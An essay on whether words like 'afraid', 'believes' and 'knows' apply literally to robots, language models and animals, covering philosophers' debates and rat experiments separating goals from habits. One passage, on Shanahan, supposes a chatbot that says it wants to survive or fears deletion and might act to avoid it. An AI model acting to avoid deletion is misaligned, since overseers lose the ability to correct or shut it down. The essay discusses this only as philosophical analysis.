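Two people can agree about everything a robot does and still disagree about whether it is afraid, or about what calling it afraid means. Calling something afraid makes several claims at once, and some of them may be true of a machine while others are false.

### "The robot is afraid"

Suppose a cleaning robot shines infrared light at the floor and measures how much is reflected. At the top of a staircase, very little light comes back, so a routine stops the wheels, backs the robot up for a second and turns it away. The programmer named this routine FEAR. A visitor who watches the robot back away says it is afraid.

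If she said this of a mouse that had just seen a cat, we could infer at least four things:

- The mouse perceives a threat.
- It is disposed to flee.
- It feels something, presumably something unpleasant.
- It has something to lose.

The first inference partly holds for the robot. Its sensor responds to a lack of reflected light, which usually means a drop, but a black rug can have the same effect. A stuffed cat may look like a real one to the mouse, but there is less reason to say that the rug looks like a drop to the robot. The mouse can also smell and hear cats, and it may learn in time that the stuffed one never moves. The robot will back away from the rug every time. One rule about reflected light covers everything it does here, so by Bennett's unity condition "it perceives a threat" adds nothing to the explanation.

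The disposition to flee is the part of the word's meaning that carries over best to the robot, though in a narrower form. A frightened mouse may run, freeze or hide, leave its food and keep away from the place the next day. The robot reverses for one second and goes back to cleaning. Nothing in the routine gives us a reason to expect a feeling. A fall would break the robot, so in a sense it has something to lose, but Long would say that the owner bears the loss.

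The meaning of the visitor's remark depends on which of these inferences she meant to allow. One way to find out is to tell her that the robot feels nothing and see how she responds.

| Reading | What she is claiming | Her likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Literal use | The robot is in the same kind of state as the mouse | "Then I was wrong." |
| New technical sense | The FEAR routine is running | "I never said it did." |
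| Metaphor | The robot's retreat is like a frightened animal's | "Of course not, but look at it go." |
| Pretence | In a game where the robot is an animal, it is afraid | "Don't spoil it." |

If the visitor spoke literally and the robot is not afraid, she is mistaken, but she has not given the word a fifth meaning. A critic who accuses her of error has therefore already taken her to be speaking literally. Many speakers have probably never chosen between these readings. Misunderstandings are likely when an engineer uses the word in the technical sense and a customer takes it literally.

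### Bennett and Hacker on whole animals

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think that psychological words belong to whole living animals. (The Bennett of the unity condition is the philosopher Jonathan Bennett.) They mainly criticise neuroscientists who write that a brain believes or decides. Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, compare brains with engines: an aeroplane needs its engines to fly, but it is the aeroplane that flies. They call applying psychological words to a brain a "mereological fallacy", after mereology, the study of parts and wholes.

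They tie the meaning of a psychological word to the behaviour that entitles us to use it. An animal may be conscious without showing it, but we can say, truly or falsely, that something is conscious only if it is the kind of thing that could show it. There is no such thing as a chair behaving thoughtfully, so "The chair is thinking" is neither true nor false.

A computer is not part of an animal, so someone who says that it remembers or calculates does not commit the mereological fallacy. Bennett and Hacker still think the remark is mistaken if the speaker means it literally. A filing cabinet stores information but does not remember it. A slide rule gives the result of a calculation, but they think that literal calculation requires a grasp of numbers and knowledge of rules, and a slide rule has neither.

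Dennett replied that psychological words can be used in a weaker sense. He agreed that no part of a brain has a full belief. But a young child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor before she properly knows what a doctor is, and in his view part of a brain can likewise sort of believe that there is an open door a few feet ahead. *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) describes this strategy as applying the intentional stance to the brain and ascribing simpler and simpler psychological capacities to it. The strategy is attractive because the simplest parts need so little intelligence that a mechanism could do their work. Dennett would also apply psychological words to computers in this weaker sense.

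Bennett and Hacker answer that the child's behaviour meets some of the usual standards for belief. When asked where the doctor is, she says "In there" and points to her father's office. If she sees the cat run under the sofa, she toddles over to look for it. No part of a brain can point or walk. They say that claiming a brain "sort of" believes things is like claiming it is "sort of" an ocean because it has waves.

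This is a good answer about brains, but it works less well against robots. A robot with a camera could follow the cat to the sofa, shine a lamp underneath and try behind the curtains if the cat was not there, which is most of what the child does. If Bennett and Hacker denied that the robot really looks for the cat, they would need a reason other than its behaviour. They could say that it is a device we built for our own ends, or that it is not alive, which was the reason Ziff and Long gave.

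Bennett and Hacker allow that we could introduce a secondary use of a word by convention, for example by calling a person's brain conscious whenever the person is, but they think this would explain nothing. Dennett had recommended Noam Chomsky's term "cognizing" as a model for extending the word "knowledge". Chomsky used it for the relation in which all human beings, even newborn babies, supposedly stand to the principles of grammar. Bennett and Hacker object that people who cognize a principle cannot state it, do not recognise it when someone tells them what it is, never learned it and could not teach it. "Apart from that, cognizing is just like knowing!" they add sarcastically. They are listing inferences that we can draw from "knowing" but not from "cognizing", as we did with the robot's fear. Chomsky's word at least looks new, so readers have some warning that not everything true of knowing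 is true of cognizing, but they get no such warning when a programmer writes FEAR.

### Figdor's case for literal use

Biologists regularly report that neurons prefer some stimuli to others, that fruit flies decide and that bacteria communicate. Figdor (2014), in *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, argues that we should take such reports literally unless we have a reason not to. She calls her position Literalism.

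Figdor's case relies on mathematical models that scientists apply to both people and other organisms. One is the drift-diffusion model, which describes a choice between two options as a running total of noisy evidence, *x*. In each short interval *dt*, the total changes by *v dt* plus a random amount, where *v* is the strength of the evidence for one option over the other. The subject chooses one option when *x* reaches an upper limit and the other when it reaches a lower limit. Weak evidence therefore produces slower choices and more mistakes. Psychologists used the model for human decisions, and it also fits the behaviour of fruit flies. Figdor takes this as a reason to think that "decide" refers to the same thing for people and for flies.

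She compares the change to what happened to "see". We first understood vision from our own case, but nobody now thinks that a mantis shrimp, whose eyes are very unlike ours, sees only in a weakened sense. In *Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, she adds a comparison with "water". People used the word long before they knew what water was, and they went on talking about the same stuff after chemistry corrected their ideas. Our understanding of psychological words may be corrected in the same way.

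Literalism is a claim about meaning, so it could be correct even if every sentence saying that flies decide were false. Figdor also doesn't limit in advance what psychological words can apply to. Biologists' findings have so far concerned living things, but she calls this restriction empirical and says it may be temporary, given progress in artificial intelligence.

Her main opponents hold what she calls the Technical view, that psychological words refer to something different when scientists apply them to flies. On one version, the words refer only to behaviour. On the other, they refer to a weaker capacity related to the human one, as in Dennett's "sort of believe". *The Technical View, and Summing Up* gives her objection to both, which is that somebody has to show, without assuming it, that the features we associate with human deciding are what make something a decision. Until then, she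 thinks, calling the fly's version "attenuated" merely assumes that the human case sets the standard.

In *Why I am not a literalist*, Drayson (2020) replies that Figdor relies on a controversial interpretation of scientific models, and that even if it were correct, it would not show that psychological words are changing as radically as she claims. An example from physics supports the first objection. The equation for a pendulum making small swings also describes the current in a circuit with a coil and a capacitor, but no one concludes that the circuit literally swings. A shared equation shows that two systems have a common structure, but it does not settle whether a word names that structure.

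For "decide", the structure may well be most of what we mean. "Afraid" is a harder case. A model in which signs of danger accumulate to a limit and trigger a retreat could fit both the mouse and a more capable version of the cleaning robot, but it would leave out the feeling, which many people would regard as the main part of fear. Figdor does not claim that science will find a reference for every psychological word, and she mentions orichalcum, a legendary metal with no place in the periodic table. "Afraid" might also split into two terms, one for the threat response that the mouse and the robot share and another for the feeling.

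### Whether "afraid" describes the speaker

Figdor, Bennett and Hacker all ask which uses of a word are justified. Noh (2023), in *Interpreting ordinary uses of psychological and moral terms in the AI domain*, asks instead what speakers mean by a word, whether or not their use of it is justified.

Two people can use the same words to express different thoughts. A follower of Kant and a utilitarian might both say, "You should not harm dogs." The utilitarian means that we owe this to the dog, as we would to a child, while the Kantian means that we owe it to ourselves to avoid becoming cruel. Similarly, someone who agrees that a robot feels pain when damaged might mean only that its program will make it act as if it were in pain.

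Noh considers three ways in which talk about robots might not be literal. Speakers might intend a technical sense, follow a social habit without thinking, or express their own sympathetic feelings. After comparing these accounts with experiments on how people respond to robots, he rejects all three for words such as "believes", "knows" and "decides". He concludes that people apply these words to robots much as they apply them to one another. He accepts the third account for emotion words, because he thinks people who call a robot afraid are referring to their own feelings of empathy.

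However, the visitor's remark is not used like a report about herself. If her friend says, "No, it isn't afraid, it's just avoiding the stairs," he seems to contradict her. He would not contradict her if she had said only that she felt sorry for it, since he may know that she does. She can also say, "If it's afraid, it will back away again," without feeling anything yet.

Noh's evidence may instead show why people say that robots are afraid. A father's pride may lead him to call his son a genius, but he is still making a claim about his son, which may be false. In the same way, empathy could lead the visitor to make a literal claim about the robot. Noh himself thinks that when ordinary speakers extend emotion words to robots, their judgements about which things have emotions are fallacious. That mistake is easier to understand if they really are ascribing emotions to the robots.

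### McDermott's neutral names

The name FEAR may mislead the programmer before anyone else. The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned his colleagues about such names in "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (April 1976). According to Ireson-Paine's summary, the paper discusses three mistakes, one of which is "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic here is a name that reminds programmers what a piece of code is for, and it is wishful when the code does much less than the name suggests.

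McDermott describes a researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. In the passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, he says this researcher is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott says the researcher should instead call the loop G0034 and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

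With the original name replaced by G0034, the description of the cleaning robot becomes "When little light comes back, G0034 reverses the wheels." We can still infer that the robot will avoid most staircases, because that follows from what the code does. But the description no longer suggests that the robot has a feeling, because only the name made that seem likely.

However, a neutral name cannot show that a psychological description is false. A neuroscientist could label the circuits that are active in a frightened mouse N0034 and report that N0034 fires and the leg muscles contract. The report would sound no more like a description of fear than the robot's code does, but the mouse would be just as frightened. McDermott's remedy removes a bad reason for believing that the program understands, but the researcher still has to look for good reasons.

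Neutral names can also be too broad. *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* (Floridi and Nobre, 2024) reproduces McCarthy's account of inventing the term "artificial intelligence" while seeking money for a 1956 summer study. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's group preferred "complex information processing". McCarthy agreed that this was very neutral, but said it failed to identify their field because anyone could claim to process complex information.

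### What a language model "knows"

Programmers no longer have to supply misleading psychological words, because a language model can write "I know" or "I'm afraid" itself. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has written influential advice on how to talk about such systems.

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda. Bob says he thinks it is Burundi. Alice then asks BOT, a question-answering system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. It would be natural for her to say that Bob and BOT both knew.

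Bob understands that a person has asked him something, and he answers in order to tell her. If she doubted him, he could look in a book, ask someone else or argue the point. The model inside BOT calculates which words are likely to come next. Shanahan grants that one might say the model knows that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but that is different from knowing where Burundi is. The model can predict equally well that "little" will follow "Twinkle, twinkle", and those words don't state a fact that could be known.

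Shanahan separates the model from the system around it, much as Bennett and Hacker separate engines from aeroplanes. He thinks it is a category mistake to ascribe beliefs to the bare model. We may say that the model contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" would be a figure of speech. It makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but he answers that one as simple as BOT does not, because it cannot check its words against the world.

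Much of what Bob knows about Africa is presumably unchecked too. So Shanahan's argument has to be that Bob could check it, and would change his mind if the book contradicted him. Others doubt that a system needs even this much contact with the world. Goldstein and Levinstein set out to refute several sceptical arguments, including the claim that a model that receives only text cannot understand questions about anything outside the text.

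Shanahan does not want to ban psychological words. Saying "My phone thinks we're in the car park" does no harm, because nobody then tries to reason with the phone. *Simulacra as conscious exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) explains why such words cause more trouble when used of chatbots. If someone says a thermostat thinks the room is too cold, we do not expect to discuss the weather with it. But if someone says ChatGPT thinks Carlos Alcaraz is the Wimbledon champion, we expect to be able to talk to it about tennis, and we can. Because so many of the usual inferences hold for chatbots, people have little reason to notice the ones that fail.

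In this later paper, Shanahan suggests we think of a simple chatbot as playing the part of someone with beliefs. That lets us use ordinary psychological words to predict what it will write, as we might for a character in a play. He also thinks the gap between playing the part and actually having beliefs is closing. Agents that can search the web or run programs can consult the world, which makes it more legitimate to speak literally of their beliefs. The same goes for goals and intentions, since an assistant that plans and makes a purchase causes a shop to send a real item.

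Shanahan is unwilling to attribute needs and desires to an agent of this kind. It has no body, no personal history and no memory of its own life, so if it writes that it wants to survive, he regards this as role play by something with no self worth preserving. The same would apply to a chatbot that wrote that it was afraid of deletion. Unlike the cleaning robot, it could discuss the threat fluently and perhaps act to avoid it, but Shanahan would say that it had nothing to lose. He allows that a longer life and a persistent memory might begin to change this.

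"Role play" needs the same caution as Long's comparison of an android to an actor. In its full ordinary sense, the phrase implies that the chatbot has its own intentions behind the ones it is playing. Shanahan introduced it to avoid crediting chatbots with human psychology, so he cannot mean it in that sense.

### Quasi-beliefs and their critics

The philosopher David Chalmers uses terms that leave open whether a machine has beliefs and desires. On his definition, a system has a *quasi-belief* that something is so if it would count as believing this under an appropriate scheme for interpreting its behaviour. Quasi-desires are defined in the same way. Suppose a chatbot says that the last train leaves at ten, plans an evening around that time and corrects a user who says eleven. It has the quasi-belief that the train leaves at ten, whether or not it also has the belief.

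Interpretivists would drop the prefix "quasi-", since they require nothing more than this for a belief. Their opponents can accept that a machine has quasi-beliefs while denying that it has beliefs. In a May 2026 talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2026) claimed that we are talking to "at least quasi-agents". He identified each one with a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than with the model or the hardware. The quasi-agents in two conversations with the same model could then have opposite quasi-beliefs without either contradicting itself.

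One objection is that quasi-states are too easy to attribute. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. He feels that ELIZA differs from a language model in kind, not just in degree, and that the prefix "quasi-" hides this difference.

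A defender of the definition could say that ELIZA does not pass for long as a person who wants to know more about you. Such a person would notice if you said you were an only child and then complained about your sister, but ELIZA would turn both remarks into questions. Under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, it might have only a very feeble quasi-desire, or none. But any stretch of behaviour fits many interpretations, so how strict the definition is depends on which scheme counts as appropriate.

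Congdon also thinks that philosophers must eventually decide whether a language model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. DeVita's complaint that explanations by quasi-belief are hollow comes from a similar impatience. Neither objection shows that the term is useless in the meantime. Without a theory of belief, a researcher can still test whether a model's quasi-beliefs stay the same when somebody rephrases a question. The term is inadequate only for people who need to know whether a model really has beliefs or desires, such as someone deciding whether its quasi-desires deserve any moral weight.

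### New words, and what a prefix can do

Other writers prefer to replace the words. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review many such proposals and add their own. They suggest *agentic tool* for a system that pursues goals with some independence but gets its objectives from human designers and users, so that the name itself indicates that the system's purpose is derived. They also introduce *linguistic pareidolia* for the impression that there must be a mind behind fluent text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

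Several of the proposals they review would replace "hallucination", the usual word for a false statement that a language model makes up. A person who hallucinates experiences something that is not there, but nothing similar need happen in the model. One suggested replacement, "AI mirage", attributes the illusion to the user, but a citation can be false even when the user isn't fooled by it. Others prefer "confabulation", which doctors use for patients who fill gaps in their memory, or "bullshit", which implies indifference to the truth. Both words also invite inferences about the model's psychology.

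Even plain terms can mislead. When a model writes out steps before its answer, many researchers call the text its reasoning. Freire and colleagues report a proposal to call the steps "intermediate computations" instead, but they also note that the text may not faithfully describe the process that produced the answer. The proposed term could easily lead people to conclude that it does.

Freire and colleagues accept psychological words as shorthand if the speaker makes clear how far the comparison extends. That condition helps to settle what use a prefix such as "pseudo-" or "proto-" has. Bennett and Hacker mocked Dennett's "sort of believe" by asking whether a part of the brain that sort of believes something has a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action. They thought nobody could say what follows from premises about pseudo-expecting and proto-wanting.

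Chalmers's prefix "quasi-" is clearer, because he has defined it. Suppose a travel assistant quasi-wants to book the cheapest flight and quasi-believes that the cheapest one leaves at six. We can predict that it will actually book the six o'clock flight, but we can't infer that it will be disappointed if the flight is full. If the definition were extended to "quasi-afraid", we could still draw whatever inferences the behaviour supported about threats and fleeing, but it would remain open whether the system feels anything or has anything to lose.

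The definition prevents the distortion here, and the prefix only reminds readers that a definition exists. A reader who has never seen the definition might take "quasi-afraid" to mean slightly afraid, afraid in some strange way, or not afraid at all. People in a hurry also tend to drop prefixes, and headline writers will leave them out. Where a lot depends on the inference, it is safer to state it outright, for example by saying that the robot will back away from stairs and that there is no reason to think it minds them.

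Floridi and Nobre doubt that anyone can reform language by decree, but they expect technical meanings to adjust on their own as knowledge improves. Their example is "alcohol", which comes from an Arabic word for a fine metallic powder that people used as eyeliner. Alchemists extended it to refined essences in general, and chemists now use it for a class of compounds. Nobody today expects alcohol to be a powder. That is encouraging, but the confusion became impossible only after the eyeliner sense faded from English. "Afraid" will keep its ordinary sense as long as there are frightened people and animals, so it will still be easy to draw the ordinary inferences when the word is used of a machine.

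### Describing people as machines

Brain scientists have also borrowed terms from computing and information theory. Floridi and Nobre list "encoding", "channel", "filtering" and "parallel processing" among them. In 1967 the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared the study of human cognition to finding out how somebody had programmed a computer. Floridi and Nobre think the comparison has been very productive, but that researchers go too far when they treat the brain as if it really carried out the calculations in their models.

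Bennett and Hacker make a similar complaint about the claim that a brain contains information as a book does. A book contains information because people wrote it in a language that others can read. A scientist can learn about past weather from the rings in a tree trunk, but nobody wrote that information there, and Bennett and Hacker think the same is true of the brain.

Some words have been borrowed in both directions. Engineers took "memory" from people and used it for the parts of a computer that store data. Psychologists then described human remembering as storage and retrieval. This borrowing helped to create the similarity that people now observe when they say that computers and humans both store and retrieve information.

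The general term for describing people as machines is *mechanomorphism*, which dates from 1948. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) uses the title word for a new variety, the biased belief that human thought works like a language model. He thinks the belief is encouraged by how much models write like people, which makes it tempting to infer that people think like models, and by the ready availability of words such as "prompting" and "training data" for describing ourselves. He accepts some comparisons, since people also predict and imitate. He also says there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has.

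The test for "afraid" also works here. Suppose a lawyer says that a witness who remembers a locked door is "just predicting the next word". If this were literally true, her answer would depend on which words usually go together, and there would be no point in asking whether she had tried the handle. But she can say that she tried it twice, show the court which way it turned, and withdraw her statement if a photograph proves her wrong. Capraro gives a more serious example from medicine, in which a doctor who thinks of patients mainly as sources of text may miss how ill a fluent patient looks.

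## Animal experiments that separate aims from mechanical response

Since the 1940s, psychologists have run tests on real rats comparable to Dennett's imaginary case of a mouse that takes a fifth step when somebody moves the bar an inch farther away. These tests are hard to design because an aim and a routine usually produce the same movements. Suppose a rat has learned to find food in the right-hand arm of a maze and always turns right at the junction. It may be heading for the place where it expects food, or the junction may trigger a right turn. The experimenter can't tell which by watching the rat, and so has to change the setup so that the two explanations predict different movements.

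### Morgan's canon and the digger wasp

In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule for cases like this, now called Morgan's canon, that we should not credit an animal with a higher mental capacity if a lower one is enough to explain what it did. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by putting his head between the railings and lifting the latch. Morgan had watched him learn, and knew that Tony had first lifted the latch by accident while looking out at the road, and had become quicker only gradually. A visitor who had not seen this might have thought that the dog understood latches.

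Morgan's canon is a sensible guard against overestimating animals, but an explanation that follows it can still be wrong. An animal may use a higher capacity where a lower one would have done, as people do when they count three apples they could have recognised as three at a glance. Morgan later added that the canon does not rule out explaining behaviour by a higher capacity if we have independent evidence that the animal has it.

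A story about digger wasps shows how the preference for simple explanations can go wrong. A female digger wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in alone, seemingly to check that all is well, and then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre described moving the cricket a short way off while the wasp was in the burrow. Each of the forty times he moved it, she brought it back to the entrance and went in to check again. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as a case of apparent intelligence that turns out to be a fixed routine.

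The philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story's history in *The Sphex Story* (2013) and found that writers had simplified it. Fabre found another colony whose wasps, after two or three interruptions, pulled the cricket straight in. Later observers also got mixed results, and the wasps did not generally repeat the routine endlessly. Keijzer adds that checking again may be useful to a wasp whose prey has moved. The wasps may still be following a routine, but the observations do not show that they are as rigid as they are in the story.

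### Going to a place or repeating a turn

The American psychologists Edward Tolman and Clark Hull disagreed about what rats learn in mazes. Hull held that a reward strengthens the connection between a stimulus and a response, until reaching a junction in the maze is enough to trigger a turn. He advised psychologists to regard an animal as "a completely self-maintaining robot" to avoid attributing human thoughts to it (Goodman 2021, *Place vs. Response Learning*). Tolman thought that rats learn the layout of their surroundings and come to expect food in a particular place.

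In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut* (1946), Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish defined "expect" by a test, since it sounds like the sort of word Hull distrusted. A hungry rat learns a path to food, then finds that path blocked and several others open. By their definition, the rat expects food at a location if it takes the path that points straight there. They trained rats on a roundabout route and then gave them a fan of 18 new paths. The most popular path, chosen by 36% of the rats, ended close to where the food had been. However, a lamp near the food had shone along the last stretch of the old route, so some rats may have steered by the light, much as Khepera did.

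In another experiment published that year, the same three researchers directly compared learning to go to a place with learning to repeat a turn. They started each rat from either the north or the south arm of a cross-shaped maze. For one group, the food was always in the same arm, so the rats had to turn left from one start and right from the other. The second group always had to turn the same way, so the food's location depended on where the rat started. Training continued until a rat made ten correct runs in a row. *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats* (Whyte, 2009) reports that every rat in the place group managed this, but only three of the eight in the turning group did so within 72 trials.

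Tolman and his colleagues concluded that rats can learn either to head for the goal or to turn right by habit, but that heading for the goal is "simpler and more primitive". If so, Morgan's canon is harder to apply than it looks, because the rats had much more trouble learning the fixed turn, which most people would rank as the lower capacity.

Other laboratories soon got the opposite result. Blodgett and McCutchan (1948) trained rats with a reflecting disc as the only landmark. When they moved the disc to the other side of the room, most of the rats ignored it and made their usual turn. By 1957 Frank Restle had concluded that rats are not by nature place learners or turn learners, and will use whatever relevant cues they have. Goodman reviews later work showing that rats are more likely to go to the place in a room full of visible landmarks, and more likely to repeat the turn under stress.

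Tolman's rats may have learned a direction rather than a place, since a rat that always runs west from the junction will reach the same arm from either start. To separate the two, Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews (1949) slid the maze sideways between trials, so that rats had to run in different directions to reach one spot in the room. These rats made more errors than any other group. Skinner and colleagues confirmed the difficulty in 2003, but found that rats learned the place easily if the maze was turned round instead. They suggested that after a sideways shift the view from the start looked so similar that the rats did not notice the change. If so, the errors came from how the surroundings appeared to the rats, which is what a psychological explanation would cite. Even so, a given rat may have learned less than "it expects food under the window" implies, since "it expects food to the west"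 often fits its behaviour just as well.

Packard and McGaugh (1996) found that the same rat can switch between going to a place and repeating a turn. They always started their rats from the same arm of the maze and put the food in the same place, so either strategy would work. On the eighth day, after 28 trials, they started each rat from the opposite arm. A rat going to the place now had to make the opposite turn, while one repeating its turn would end up in the wrong arm. They gave the rats another 28 trials and tested them again on day 16. Before each test, they injected some rats with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, to silence either the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus, two structures deep in the brain. Other rats received harmless saline.

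| Injection before the test | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Saline | Went to the place | Repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Went to the place | Went to the place |

The last row is the most revealing because it shows that the rats still remembered the place after the turn became habitual. On day 16, an ordinary rat made its habitual turn, but a rat whose caudate nucleus had been inactivated went to where the food had been. *Place versus response learning revisited*, a study using a maze with arms like the spokes of a wheel, also found that well-trained rats did well on separate tests of place and of turning.

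In these results, a physical finding also helps to decide between two accounts of what a rat is doing, as Long expected some physiological findings to do. But the results do not show that a rat that goes to the place goes there *for the food*. People who have moved house sometimes drive to their old address after work, steering flexibly through traffic to reach it, though they have no wish to be there. To find out whether the rat is going for the food, the experimenter has to change how much it wants the food and see whether its behaviour changes.

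### Making the food unattractive

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to do this with a lever in place of a maze. They worked as follows:

1. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food. The rats also received another type of food for nothing.
2. They gave half the rats an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing. The method was to let a rat eat the food and then make it ill with an injection of lithium chloride. The other half, the control group, acquired an aversion to the free food.
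3. They returned all the rats to the lever, but pressing it no longer produced any food.

The rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed the lever less than the control rats. Both groups had been ill and had come to dislike a food, so neither sickness nor a general loss of appetite explains the difference. Adams and Dickinson also checked afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong.

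The test works only because no food arrives in step 3. If the lever still delivered food, the rats would learn that pressing now led to something nasty, and Hull could say that the bad taste was weakening the connection between lever and press. Without food, the rats have only what they learned before. On Hull's account, food strengthens that connection during training and has no further role, so the sight of the lever should trigger as many presses as ever, whatever the rat now thinks of the food. An immediate drop in pressing suggests that the rat combined its knowledge that pressing brings this food with its knowledge that the food is no longer worth having. If a rat keeps pressing at the old rate, the lever and the box are probably triggering the movement, which psychologists call a habit.

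*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes later studies in which thirsty rats pressed for sugar solution in a single session and were then made ill once. At the next test they pressed as before, unless they had tasted the solution again in the meantime. The illness had apparently changed how the solution would taste to them, but they had to taste it again before this affected what they worked for. However, the psychologist Robert Rescorla found that rats cut back even without a second taste.

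Balleine and colleagues thought the discrepancy might depend on how close the action was to the food. They trained rats to perform two actions in sequence to get the sugar, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After the illness, rats performed the second action less whether or not they had tasted the sugar again, but they performed the first less only if they had tasted it. The researchers concluded that the first action depended on how valuable the rat had found the sugar. They attributed the change in the second to a Pavlovian process, in which things closely associated with food become less attractive when the food does.

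An immediate drop therefore does not quite prove an aim, because the lever itself may have become less attractive. Dickinson and others addressed this in the 1990s by training rats to push a single pole to the left for one food and to the right for another. Both movements used the same pole, so a change in its attractiveness could not favour one direction. When one food lost its value, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it. This is hard to explain unless the rats had learned which food each movement earned.

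### When pressing becomes a habit

In 1982 Adams reported that long training could remove the effect. Rats that had earned 100 food pellets pressed the lever less once he had made the pellets unattractive, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Similarly, many people flick the light switch when they enter a dark room during a power cut, even though they know it will not work.

Dickinson argued in *Actions and Habits* (1985) that long training produces habits because the rat comes to press at a steady rate, not because of the number of presses. A rat that presses steadily stops finding out what happens when it presses more or less. As support, he pointed out that even short training can produce habits if the amount of food depends only loosely on the amount of pressing. He concluded that "the same activity can be either an action or a habit", depending on how the animal learned it. Long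 training does not always produce habits, though. In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Rescorla found that rats were still sensitive to the value of the food after extensive training.

Producing habits in people by training them for longer has proved harder still. Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues seemed to have done it in 2009. Their 31 volunteers pressed keys for snacks, some for one day and others for three, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days were more inclined to keep pressing for that snack.

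*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five failures to get such a result. In one of the experiments, a white square on the left or right of a screen warned of an electric shock to that wrist, and pressing a pedal in time prevented it. One group of 36 people had 6 practice trials and another of 38 had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the participants. Extra practice did not make people more likely to keep pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist. Two of the other failures were attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment.

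Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) then tried again with more than 300 people at four laboratories, after publicly registering their plan. In *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression*, they reported no significant effect of longer training at any site. When they combined their results with the earlier ones, people in both groups had cut back on the snack they were tired of. The standardised size of this reduction was 0.54 after moderate training and 0.41 after extensive training, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants with little stress seemed to become habitual with practice, as rats do, while highly stressed ones seemed habitual from the start. The researchers found this pattern by exploring the data afterwards, so it needs a fresh test.

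These results do not show that people lack habits, since a few days of pressing keys may be too little to create one, especially in volunteers who are paying attention because they know they are being studied. The results do show that we should be careful about inferring a habit from continued pressing. As de Wit and colleagues point out, pressing may continue because a habit is strong or because control by goals is weak. *Kicking the habit* (2018) reports that people whose behaviour had looked habitual in one such test had knowledge of the outcomes that could have guided them. A volunteer might also keep pressing out of politeness. With suitable controls, a drop in pressing is fairly good evidence of an aim, but continued pressing is weaker evidence of a habit.

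### Criteria for belief and desire

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson turned these tests into two criteria for explaining an animal's act by a belief and a desire. The belief criterion requires the animal to act because of what it has learned about the act's effect, so its behaviour should change if the act stops having that effect. The desire criterion requires the behaviour to change when the outcome becomes more or less valuable to the animal. Rats that press a lever after moderate training seem to meet both criteria. After enough training to form a habit, they make the same movements but fail the desire criterion.

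Even walking up to food may not show that an animal believes this will get it the food. Heyes and Dickinson discuss an experiment by Wayne Hershberger in which a food bowl retreated at twice the chicks' speed when they ran towards it, and came to them when they ran away. If the chicks had been approaching because they had learned that approaching gets food, they should have learned to turn round, but they kept chasing the bowl. If rats are like chicks in this respect, a hungry rat that crosses a room to a dish gives poorer evidence of belief than one that presses a lever, although crossing the room seems a far more natural case of an animal going after what it wants.

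Failing the criterion in a very strange environment does not decisively show that Hershberger's chicks lacked beliefs. They may have believed that approaching food gets you nearer to it, and been reluctant to give up a belief that had always been right before. They may have needed longer, or evolution may have equipped them to revise other beliefs but not this one. Drivers learning to reverse with a trailer also keep turning the wheel the wrong way, and nobody doubts that they have beliefs about steering. But drivers improve, and even before they improve they can say what is going wrong. A belief that no amount of contrary experience would change, and that showed itself only in running forwards, would be hard to tell from a reflex.

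The opposite objection is that the criteria are too easy to meet. A short computer program could record which lever delivers which pellet, score the value of each pellet separately, and choose the lever whose pellet scores higher. It would stop choosing a lever as soon as somebody lowered the score of its pellet. Researchers have since put artificial agents through similar tests. Anyone who thinks it absurd to say that this program wants pellets has to treat the criteria as necessary but not sufficient. Someone with Dennett's view of belief could accept that the program wants pellets, while Long would say that it has nothing to gain from them.

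A related complaint is that the rat's supposed belief is very thin, like the beliefs McCarthy ascribed to a thermostat, because the lever experiments give evidence of it only in the rat's pressing. This matters if we want to know how much of the ordinary meaning of "believes" applies to rats, but less if we only want to know whether the rat presses in order to get the food, since that requires only a belief connecting the pressing with the food.

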